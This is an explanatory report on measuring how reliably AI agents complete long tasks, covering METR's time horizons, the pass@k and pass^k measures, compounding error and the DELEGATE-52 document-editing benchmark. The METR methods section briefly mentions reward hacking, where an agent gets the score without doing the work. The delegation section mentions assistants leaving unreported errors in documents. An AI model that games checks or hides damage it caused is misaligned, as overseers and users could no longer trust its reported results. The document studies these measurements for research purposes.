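# How Fast Language Models Are Becoming Reliable on Long Tasks

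## What reliability on long tasks means and how its growth is measured

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and edit documents. Developers increasingly run these models as agents. An agent picks an action, such as opening a file or running a calculation, receives the result, and picks the next action until it stops. Agents can take on work that would occupy a skilled person for hours. Whether that person can then leave the agent unsupervised depends on its reliability, which is how consistently it does a task correctly, as distinct from whether it can do the task at all.

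### Agents, long tasks and delegation

A small charity might keep its accounts in a text file and ask an AI assistant for twenty edits in a row, such as splitting this ledger into separate files by type of expense, merging them back in date order, and converting the amounts to euros. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) built from chains of edits like these. One of its documents is the real ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation.

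Each edit starts from the file the previous one produced. If the third edit drops a reimbursement, the remaining seventeen work from a ledger with a payment missing, and nothing in the later instructions would prompt the assistant to restore it. This makes the job a long-horizon task, which is one with many dependent steps, where an early mistake can spoil later work. Having many steps is not enough. METR is a research organisation that measures how well AI systems work unaided. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could share them out. Debugging a complex system does count as a long task, because each repair exposes a new fault.

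The model needs a harness to open or save the ledger. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, report that the harness often does more than the model to limit how long a task an agent can finish. A score may therefore improve because the harness improved, even if the model did not change.

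A model generation is one of a developer's successive main releases, and comparisons between generations use release dates. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in use by December 2025, and Claude Opus 5.5, in use by September 2026, belong to different generations. Size doesn't define a generation, because developers offer larger and smaller models at the same time. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers grade the output of 41 models on thousands of text-based job tasks. Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, whereas larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

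Delegation means giving a model multi-step work with little or no human checking between steps. For example, a treasurer delegates by sending the assistant all twenty requests and filing the result without comparing each edited ledger with the one before. As Laban and colleagues point out, people who delegate may lack the time or expertise to review the changes, so an error the assistant does not report can stay in the accounts.

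### Steps, text and time

The number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can read at once (its context length), and the time a run takes are different quantities, though discussions of long tasks often conflate them. Chen and colleagues treat the number of steps as a property of the task and context length as a property of the model. The two can vary independently. For example, a model that reads a whole novel to answer one question processes a lot of text in a single step.

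The ledger is the opposite case, because twenty edits make a long task but the assistant never has much to read at once. Documents in the editing benchmark are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long (a token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word), and they come with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that the edits do not need. Each edit is a fresh session, so earlier conversation does not accumulate. A failure in a late edit therefore cannot come from a ledger too big for the model.

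Time is harder to pin down because agents and humans can take very different amounts of time on the same task. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on completing audit workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record their checks on a company's accounts. Median run times were seven to twelve minutes, while auditors on the project estimated that the same tasks would take a person two to twelve hours. METR's time horizon is the length of task at which it predicts that a model will succeed at a stated rate. METR measures that length in human time, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in far less than eight hours. Tasks that take a human the same amount of time can also require different numbers of steps. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) records human working time and the agent's expected number of actions separately,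 after a pilot study in which the two diverged considerably between kinds of work.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose the assistant converts the ledger to euros correctly 90% of the time, and that each try is independent. Over five tries, it has a 99.999% chance of getting the ledger right at least once, but only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting it right every time. Researchers measure capability with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a stricter measure for reliability, pass^k ("pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts succeed.

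To estimate either one, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the estimates for one task are:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The tester then averages over tasks. With six successes in eight runs, pass@2 is 96% and pass^2 is 54%. The notations differ by one character, and specialists do mix them up. Khanal and colleagues, for example, use "pass@8" for the τ-bench result that OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on all eight tries about 25% of the time, which is pass^8. Its success rate on a single try was 61%.

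Whether one-try success or pass@k (success on at least one of k tries) matters more depends on whether someone can tell which attempt is good. A programmer with automatic tests can generate five versions and keep one that passes, but a treasurer with five conflicting ledgers has to redo the sums. A gap between the two measures shows that a model can produce solutions it doesn't produce consistently. This can be a reason to train it further, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that pass@k neither predicts nor bounds the performance that training will achieve.

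The gap is large in practice. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, reports that scores fall two- to threefold when agents must succeed in all three tries rather than at least one. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, twenty times each. Qwen3.8-27B, a small model from Alibaba, succeeded on 52% of single tries, at least once on 89% of tasks, and all twenty times on 11%. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 67% of single tries and all twenty times on 48% of tasks. The difference between the two models grows from 15 points on single tries, the usual score, to 37 points on succeeding all twenty times, the score that someone handing over work would want to know.

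These all-tries figures are still much higher than simple multiplication would give. In the audit tests by Huang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of single attempts and passed all eight attempts on 44% of tasks. If it had the same 69% chance on every task and each try were independent, it would pass all eight only 5% of the time. The actual figure is higher because success rates differ between tasks. On tasks of roughly two hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had a 50% chance on each try at the mixed tasks, it would average 50% overall and still pass all eight tries on about 33% of tasks.

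This matters for delegation because a person who knows which tasks belong to the dependable third can hand those over and keep the others. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that average accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random just as often. A low pass^k can mean that the model is erratic or that it cannot do many of the tasks at all.

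### How small errors compound

A long task differs from repeated attempts at the same task because all of its steps must go right in one run. If the assistant makes each edit correctly with probability p, and a single error ruins the ledger, the chance of a correct ledger after t edits is p^t. When p is 99%, that chance is 82% after 20 edits and 37% after 100. When p is 95%, it is 36% after 20 edits and 0.6% after 100.

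The formula can also be rearranged to find how many steps a model can complete at a chosen overall success rate s, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives as ln(s) / ln(p). With a 99% chance of getting each edit right, the assistant can make about 69 edits before its chance of a clean ledger falls to 50%. For a 90% chance the limit is ten edits, and for a 99% chance it is one. Any statement about how long a task a model can do therefore needs to include the success rate.

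This arithmetic assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of success and that the model never repairs its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration, and in their experiments accuracy per step declined as the task went on. Still, the formula gives a fair first idea of why work that looks almost right can fail as a whole. Claude Opus 5.5 satisfied 96% of the individual checks on its audit workpapers, which had about ten checks each. If the checks were independent, all ten would pass about 65% of the time, not far from the 69% of workpapers that passed every check.

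### Three scales for the same improvement

Compounding also complicates the question of how fast models improve. The table applies the formula to two possible improvements in the ledger assistant.

| Success per edit | Gain in percentage points | Failures per 1,000 edits | Chance that 20 edits all succeed | Edits at a 50% chance of a clean ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 100 to 50 | 12% to 36% | 7 to 14 |
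| 99% to 99.5% | 0.5 | 10 to 5 | 82% to 90% | 69 to 138 |

Going from 90% to 95% and going from 99% to 99.5% both halve the failures and double the length of the chain, though the first gain is ten times larger in percentage points. The first also raises the treasurer's chance of twenty clean edits by more, but only the assistant at 99.5% is close to reliable enough to trust with all twenty.

Most benchmark scores use percentage points, which don't show what share of the remaining failures an improvement eliminates. For example, a rise in success rate from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point but eliminates nine in ten failures.

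Counting halvings of the error rate corrects for this. Engineers often count in "nines" instead (90%, 99%, 99.9%), where each extra nine is a tenfold cut in errors, or a little over three halvings. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites an observation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that each further nine takes roughly equal engineering effort, which would make nines a natural scale for progress. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that the correct scale depends on what the user values. Counting halvings ignores the starting level, so a fall in failures from 40% to 20% counts the same as a fall from 1% to 0.5%, even though the first still leaves one ledger in five wrong. Halvings are also hard to measure at high reliability, where they matter most. METR (2026), in a note on the limitations of its time horizons, estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse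 tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

Doublings of task length express progress in working time, which makes them attractive for forecasts, but they do not show the success rate at which the length was measured. METR warns that a 50% horizon of a given number of hours does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Doublings also do not show how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, which can change the apparent speed of progress severalfold.

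The survey by Mertens and colleagues shows the effect by putting one set of results on all three scales. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate of the best models rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. At that pace, failures halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years, while the length of task at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. Under simple compounding, these two periods would be fairly close. They differ so much because success in this survey barely depends on length. A task ten times as long lowers the success rate by only about 7 points, so doubling the length lowers it by about 2, and one year's gain offsets four or five doublings. The curve of success against length is about four times as steep for METR's software tasks, where an equal yearly improvement in the odds of success would double task length roughly every eleven months. Mertens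 and colleagues therefore prefer to measure speed by the change in success rates.

Four sources measure progress differently and reach different conclusions about its pace. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude for METR that progress is fast, based on the length of tasks that models complete. Laban and colleagues tested models on repeated document editing and found real but incomplete progress, since newer models keep more of a document intact but still damage it over twenty edits. Rabanser and colleagues ran identical tasks repeatedly and concluded that reliability has improved only slightly while capability has climbed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses records of real work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models there manage far shorter tasks than benchmark trends imply.

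## The case for fast progress from the length of tasks models complete

METR bases its case for fast progress on time horizons. At a 50% success rate, the longest horizon grew from two seconds of human work in 2019 to about 27 hours in November 2026. How much of that growth is real depends on how METR calculates the horizons and which tasks it includes.

### From timed people to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method. The method uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and achieving a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The longest tasks take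 about 30 hours. All are checkable tasks, meaning a program can mark the result.

METR then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, as they attempted the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so one success in an hour and another in four hours give a length of two hours. Kwa and colleagues collected over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and used researchers' estimates of length for 21 tasks.

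Next, each model attempts each task several times inside a harness (eight times in the original study, six in METR's current procedure). Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a scale, the pass mark is a level that human professionals reached. METR also has people review suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the score without doing the work.

The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results:

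p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), which is the same as p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For each model, the fit finds the 50% horizon h, which is the task length at which p is 50%, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80%, which equals h / 4^(1/β). The steeper the curve, the closer together the two horizons are.

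METR estimated that GPT-5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% chance of completing tasks that take 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Those two points imply a β of about 0.8. The same curve predicts that GPT-5 will succeed on about two thirds of attempts at one-hour tasks and about a quarter of attempts at eight-hour tasks.

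Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons against release dates and found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The curve fitting does not force the horizons to grow exponentially. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out that the fit does not use release dates, and they do not dispute the exponential growth.

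To see what had improved, Kwa and colleagues also read 63 failed runs. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but 2 of 32 by OpenAI's later o1. Cases of giving up too early rose from 8 to 16, though o1 was failing at harder tasks. An agent that notices a failed action and tries something else can recover from a mistake that would have ended an earlier model's run. That would lengthen horizons even if single steps were no more accurate.

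### Horizons by release

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 models on the new set, and the table gives 50% horizons for some of them, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. METR calculates these intervals by resampling the tasks and runs at random many times and repeating the fit each time. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR (Cotra, 2026).

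| Model | Released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5 to 10.3 min) | 3.5 min (1.6 to 6.9 min) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28 to 94 min) | 60 min (32 to 106 min) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
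| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | not measured | about 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) |

METR had first listed Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes. The lower figure followed a correction to METR's curve fitting in early March.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had new, harder checkable tasks, on which public models reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. The update also included more open-ended work, and models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*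 (2026).

### Why the estimated doubling time fell

METR's headline doubling time fell from about seven months in 2025 to about four in January 2026 and 3.6 in November. The three figures are based on different models and tasks, so the drop may not reflect a steady acceleration.

| Published | Models released since | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2019 | original | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
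| January 2026 | 2019 | original | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | 2023 | original | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| January 2026 | 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 | 2024 | original | 109 days | 10-fold |
| January 2026 | 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | not comparable | new, harder tasks | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10-fold |

The doubling time falls by 65 days between the second row and the fourth. Starting the count in 2023 accounts for 31 of those days, and the new tasks account for the other 34 because they lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It also changed the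 software that runs the tests, but found that this explained only a small part of the shifts.

The rows for the original tasks are better evidence of a real acceleration, because the tasks stay the same while the doubling time falls from 196 days to 165 and then 109 as the starting date moves forward. But the later windows contain fewer models, so a few strong releases can change the estimates a lot. In August 2025, before Opus 4.5 was released, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days during 2024 and 135 days during 2025. Greenblatt read this as progress somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. Within months, newer models made the recent trend look considerably steeper.

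November's doubling time of 3.6 months is shorter than January's figure for models since 2023 but longer than its figure for models since 2024, so it does not show that progress sped up again during 2026. Readers also can't treat the November horizon of 27 hours as a continuation of the earlier ones. At that pace, horizons grow almost sixfold in nine months, so 12 hours in February would have become nearly 70 by November. Working backwards from 27 hours gives about five hours in February, just below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. Either the harder tasks produce lower estimates for the same model, the February estimate was too high, or growth slowed.

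The general pattern also appears outside METR's own tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a test built from repairs to public software projects, they found an even shorter doubling time of around 70 days. They suspected that the test's time estimates were too low for its easier tasks, which would exaggerate the speed of progress. They also rated METR's longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate.

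### A forecast withdrawn after seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Cotra's median guess was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours, which Cotra raised to allow for a possible acceleration.

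By 5 March Cotra had concluded that the forecast was much too low. Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon more than twice as long. The task set had 19 software engineering tasks that METR expected to take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Cotra now guessed that agents would pass a horizon of 100 hours on tasks like METR's by the end of the year.

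Published results have not supported that revision. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, which is close to Cotra's original median and far below 100. But Cotra was forecasting for the earlier tasks, and the November tasks were harder. A model that reaches 27 hours on the new set might well score higher on the older set, if the older set could still measure it.

That last condition had already failed by spring. If a model solves most of the longest tasks available, the length at which it would fail half the time is close to or beyond the length of those tasks, so the data barely constrain the estimate. Doubling the number of long tasks had reduced the upper bound for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, but for Opus 4.6, one release later, the upper bound was more than five times the central estimate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged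 that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and that METR needed to build much longer ones.

Cotra observes that a month-long software project can be divided fairly easily among several people, while debugging a single failing test can't usefully be. Tasks at a horizon of several weeks might therefore be collections of shorter jobs more than single long chains of dependent steps. If so, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

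### How far errors in the human times matter

METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and relied on estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of all 228 tasks as having lengths based on an expert's judgment because METR had no valid timings. The newest models' horizons therefore depend most on the tasks whose lengths are least certain.

METR originally responded that errors in task difficulty affect all models together. If the sample happens to contain easy tasks, every horizon comes out too long but the slope barely changes, so Kwa and colleagues trusted the trend more than any single horizon. This argument is weaker for the longest tasks, because early models fail nearly all of them and a mistaken duration therefore mainly moves the recent end of the trend line.

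Even there, the effect on the growth rate is modest. The figure rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which is six and a half doublings, or one every five months. If METR had overestimated the length of the long tasks so badly that the true figure for Opus 4.5 was half as large, there would have been five and a half doublings, or one every six months.

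*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is a fuller check with a similar result. It carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's whole calculation, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

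A horizon in hours also depends on who is timed doing the tasks. METR uses professionals who are new to each project, much like a new contractor. On a small set of METR's own software repairs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times better. A 12-hour horizon is therefore not equivalent to 12 hours of work by a team that already knows the code.

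Nguyen and Fithian raise a different objection. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for models by a constant amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relation from the data. They found that it was close to METR's assumption over most of the range, but that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes in METR's set. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

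GPT-4 started near the bottom of that flat stretch, so about three of the doublings since 2023 required little gain in ability, and a doubling time averaged over the whole period overstates how fast ability improved. The objection is weaker for models released since early 2025, whose horizons exceed 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into hours, and after rescaling, those estimates nearly matched METR's original series. The evidence that ability rose is therefore stronger than the evidence for how it converts into human time. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between ability and human time could become flat or steep again on tasks longer than the current maximum of 30 hours.

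### How fast agents improve during a task

*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) offers evidence for a similar pace without using human time as its scale. The test, from the AI research group of the Chinese company ByteDance, measured how quickly agents improve their work as they do it. Its 134 tasks include optimising large programs, proving theorems and reconstructing a published analysis of gravitational waves. Human experts' recorded effort averaged 57 hours per task. Agents work for at least 12 hours and can submit drafts to a separate marking program, then revise using the scores or comments it returns.

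To compare model generations, ByteDance Seed chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, around 7 points out of 100. It defined learning speed as the points gained in the next two hours. Learning speed rose roughly eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A trend fitted through the two best models at each date shows learning speed doubling about every three months.

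Newer models turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, so their gains did not come only from making more attempts. In a separate experiment on 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 when it worked continuously for 12 hours, while the best of six fresh two-hour attempts scored 36.1. The agent therefore benefited from accumulated experience, not just from extra chances to get lucky.

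Learning speed cannot keep doubling for long on a scale that ends at 100, and it says little about where an agent will finish. Averaged over many tasks, the score follows a curve much like METR's, but rising with time worked:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S_max is the score the agent approaches as it keeps working, and t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there. A model can have a shorter t_mid without a higher S_max. On the full set of tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve, so working six times as long added about 12 points.

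*EdgeBench* also keeps the best draft so far, and the agent gets feedback on its drafts from a marking program. Most people who delegate work have no such program. The study therefore supports METR's pace for checkable work with frequent feedback, but it doesn't show that agents finish the same task correctly each time.

### Whether the 80% horizon grows as fast

Someone who wants to hand work over to a model will care more about the 80% horizon than the 50% one. METR says the two grow at similar rates, and expects the same for horizons at even higher success rates. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%, with the 80% horizons four to six times shorter. METR's figures for individual models fit that pattern until the summer of 2025.

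| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 sec | 10 sec | 3.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 26 min | 20 min | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (first estimate) | February 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 |

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, the 50% horizon doubled every 5.2 months and the 80% horizon every 5.7, which is close enough to support METR. But in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew more than sixfold, doubling about every ten weeks, while the 80% horizon grew two and a half times, doubling every four and a half months. Opus 4.6 became able to do some very long tasks but did not improve as much on tasks of an hour or two.

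Some of this gap comes from the change of tasks, since the first four rows use the original set and Opus 4.6 uses the enlarged one. On the enlarged set, GPT-5's 50% horizon is 3 hours 34 minutes, so reaching Opus 4.6's horizon takes two doublings instead of nearly three. METR later lowered its Opus 4.6 estimate to about 12 hours, which narrows the gap a little more. But the enlarged set may have raised GPT-5's 80% horizon too, in which case it grew even more slowly from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 than the table implies.

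Chance may account for another part. METR fits a separate steepness, β, for each model, and because there are few very long tasks, a few unexpected successes can flatten the curve and widen the gap between the two horizons. Nguyen and Fithian compared this with a version, first tried at METR, that gives all models the same β. By 11 of 12 measures, the shared β gave better predictions for tasks left out of the fit. This is some evidence that differences in steepness between models are partly noise. The comparison can't show whether the two horizons grow at the same rate, because a shared β fixes the ratio between them.

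For deciding what to delegate, it is more cautious to use the 80% series itself than to apply the faster 50% trend to it. The 80% series has a doubling time of four and a half to seven months, depending on the period, and the best model METR had measured by February 2026 had an 80% horizon of about an hour.

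## The case for real but incomplete progress from repeated document editing

A time horizon depends only on whether each run passed or failed, so it doesn't measure how much of the work in a failed run was still usable. In April 2026, Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research measured this for documents with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that tracks how much of a document's content survives 20 edits in a row. The share of content that OpenAI's models kept rose from 15% to 72% across versions dated 16 months apart. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the most, at 81%, but still lost almost a fifth of the average document.

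### An edit and its reversal

DELEGATE-52 has 310 work environments from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and subtitles. Each environment contains a real document, related files that the work does not need, and five to ten kinds of edit. Laban and colleagues avoided the high cost of paying experts to mark thousands of edits by pairing each edit with a reversal, an instruction that should restore the original document.

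For the Hack Club ledger, one pair of edits begins with an instruction to split the ledger into separate files by expense category. A new session then receives those files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger in date order. The model isn't told in either session that the edits form a pair. If it does both perfectly, the final ledger matches the original. If it omits a payment when splitting the ledger, or skips a file when merging, the final ledger is incomplete.

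Twenty edits consist of ten such pairs. Most environments have fewer than ten kinds of edit, so some kinds come round again in a new order. The reconstruction score after k edits is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

where s is the original document, ŝ is the document after k/2 pairs, and sim is a similarity function that runs from 0 to 1.

Each domain has its own similarity function, because the score must fall for harmful changes but not for harmless ones. A program called a parser first converts the document into structured data. For a recipe, the data are the ingredients with their quantities (40% of the score), the steps (40%) and the tips (20%). Rewriting 200 grams of butter as 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams can lower it severely. To calibrate the functions, Laban and colleagues removed blocks from documents and required the score to fall at least in proportion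 to the amount removed.

They also tested all 2,125 edits on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini, then repaired or deleted those that failed because of a fault in the instructions or the parser. Without this step, faulty edits would have lowered even a perfect model's score.

### How far and how fast scores rose

Across 19 models from six developers, the average loss after 20 edits was 50%. Scores ranged from 10% for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%. No one appears to have published DELEGATE-52 results for later models such as GPT-5.5, GPT-6, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 4, so the newest scores are from spring 2026.

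OpenAI is the only developer with several model generations in the test. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how many edits each model made before a quarter of the content was lost, interpolated between measured scores.

| Model | Version date | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Edits until a quarter is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 45.6% | 14.7% | under 2 |
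| o1 | December 2024 | 86.4% | 48.1% | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 88.9% | 49.5% | 5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 5 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 90.8% | 60.5% | 7 to 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 92.7% | 66.1% | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 14 |

The step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 accounts for 35 of the 57 points in the rise from 14.7% to 71.5%, which Laban and colleagues call "indicative of rapid progress". The o1 version in the test is only four weeks newer than the GPT-4o version, yet it scored 48.1%. GPT-4o is also older than its version date implies, since OpenAI first released it in May 2024. A rate of progress measured from GPT-4o therefore depends heavily on one weak starting point.

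Scores then hardly moved for eight months. OpenAI's main models, from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, all scored between 48% and 50% after 20 edits. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4.1 after two edits but no higher after 20. METR's longest 50% horizon more than doubled between February and August 2025, so one measure can rise for months while the other stays flat.

Progress was much faster over the next seven months. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the average loss fell from 52% to 29%, and the number of edits a model made before losing a quarter of the content rose from about 5 to about 14. That number doubled roughly every five months, which is within the range of METR's estimates. The number of edits before losing a tenth of the content, a stricter standard, grew more slowly, from just over two to just under four, doubling about every ten months. METR's 80% horizon also lagged behind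 its 50% horizon over much the same period.

The gains from one model to the next are less certain than the overall rise. In a side experiment, Laban and colleagues used one document from each of 50 domains. On this smaller set, GPT-5.4 scored 66.9% and GPT-5.2 scored 66.0%, so most of the gap between them disappeared. GPT-4.1 was still about 15 points behind both.

### Newer models on related tests

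*EvoCode-Bench* (2026), a test in which coding agents revise a program over several rounds, does include later models. It reports a four-attempt score in which a failed round ends the run. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.0, its successor Opus 4.7 scored 54.0, and GPT-5.5 scored 52.4. But on single rounds that start from a correct version of the earlier work, the pass rate fell from 78.9% for Opus 4.6 to 76.7% for Opus 4.7. The newer model was better at carrying work forward, but not at completing individual rounds.

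The result agrees with DELEGATE-52, where short runs were a poor guide to long ones. After two edits, GPT-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 were less than half a point apart, but after twenty Kimi K2.5 was ahead by 16 points. The coding test is small, however. The share of tasks completed in full rose from 34.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 42.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. These percentages fit a set of 26 tasks, which would mean Opus 4.6 completed nine and Opus 4.7 completed 11.

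In September 2026, *PPTBench* (2026) tested how well agents can rebuild pictures as editable slides, with GPT-6 Astra among the models. Only 32% of 18,000 reconstructions passed every check. The slide files were usually valid, and the most common failure was not preserving the original's meaning. The 32% figure pools strong and weak models, and the test involved no chain of edits, so it doesn't measure the rate of progress. But the results suggest that, well after GPT-5.4, preserving content was still a separate problem from producing a working file.

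### Critical failures

Average scores decline smoothly, but an individual document may come back almost intact from several pairs of edits and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in the next. Laban and colleagues call a loss of at least 10 points in one pair a critical failure. These failures account for 81% to 97% of the total loss, depending on the model.

| Model | Runs with at least one critical failure in 20 edits |
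|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 72% |
| GPT-5.1 | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% |

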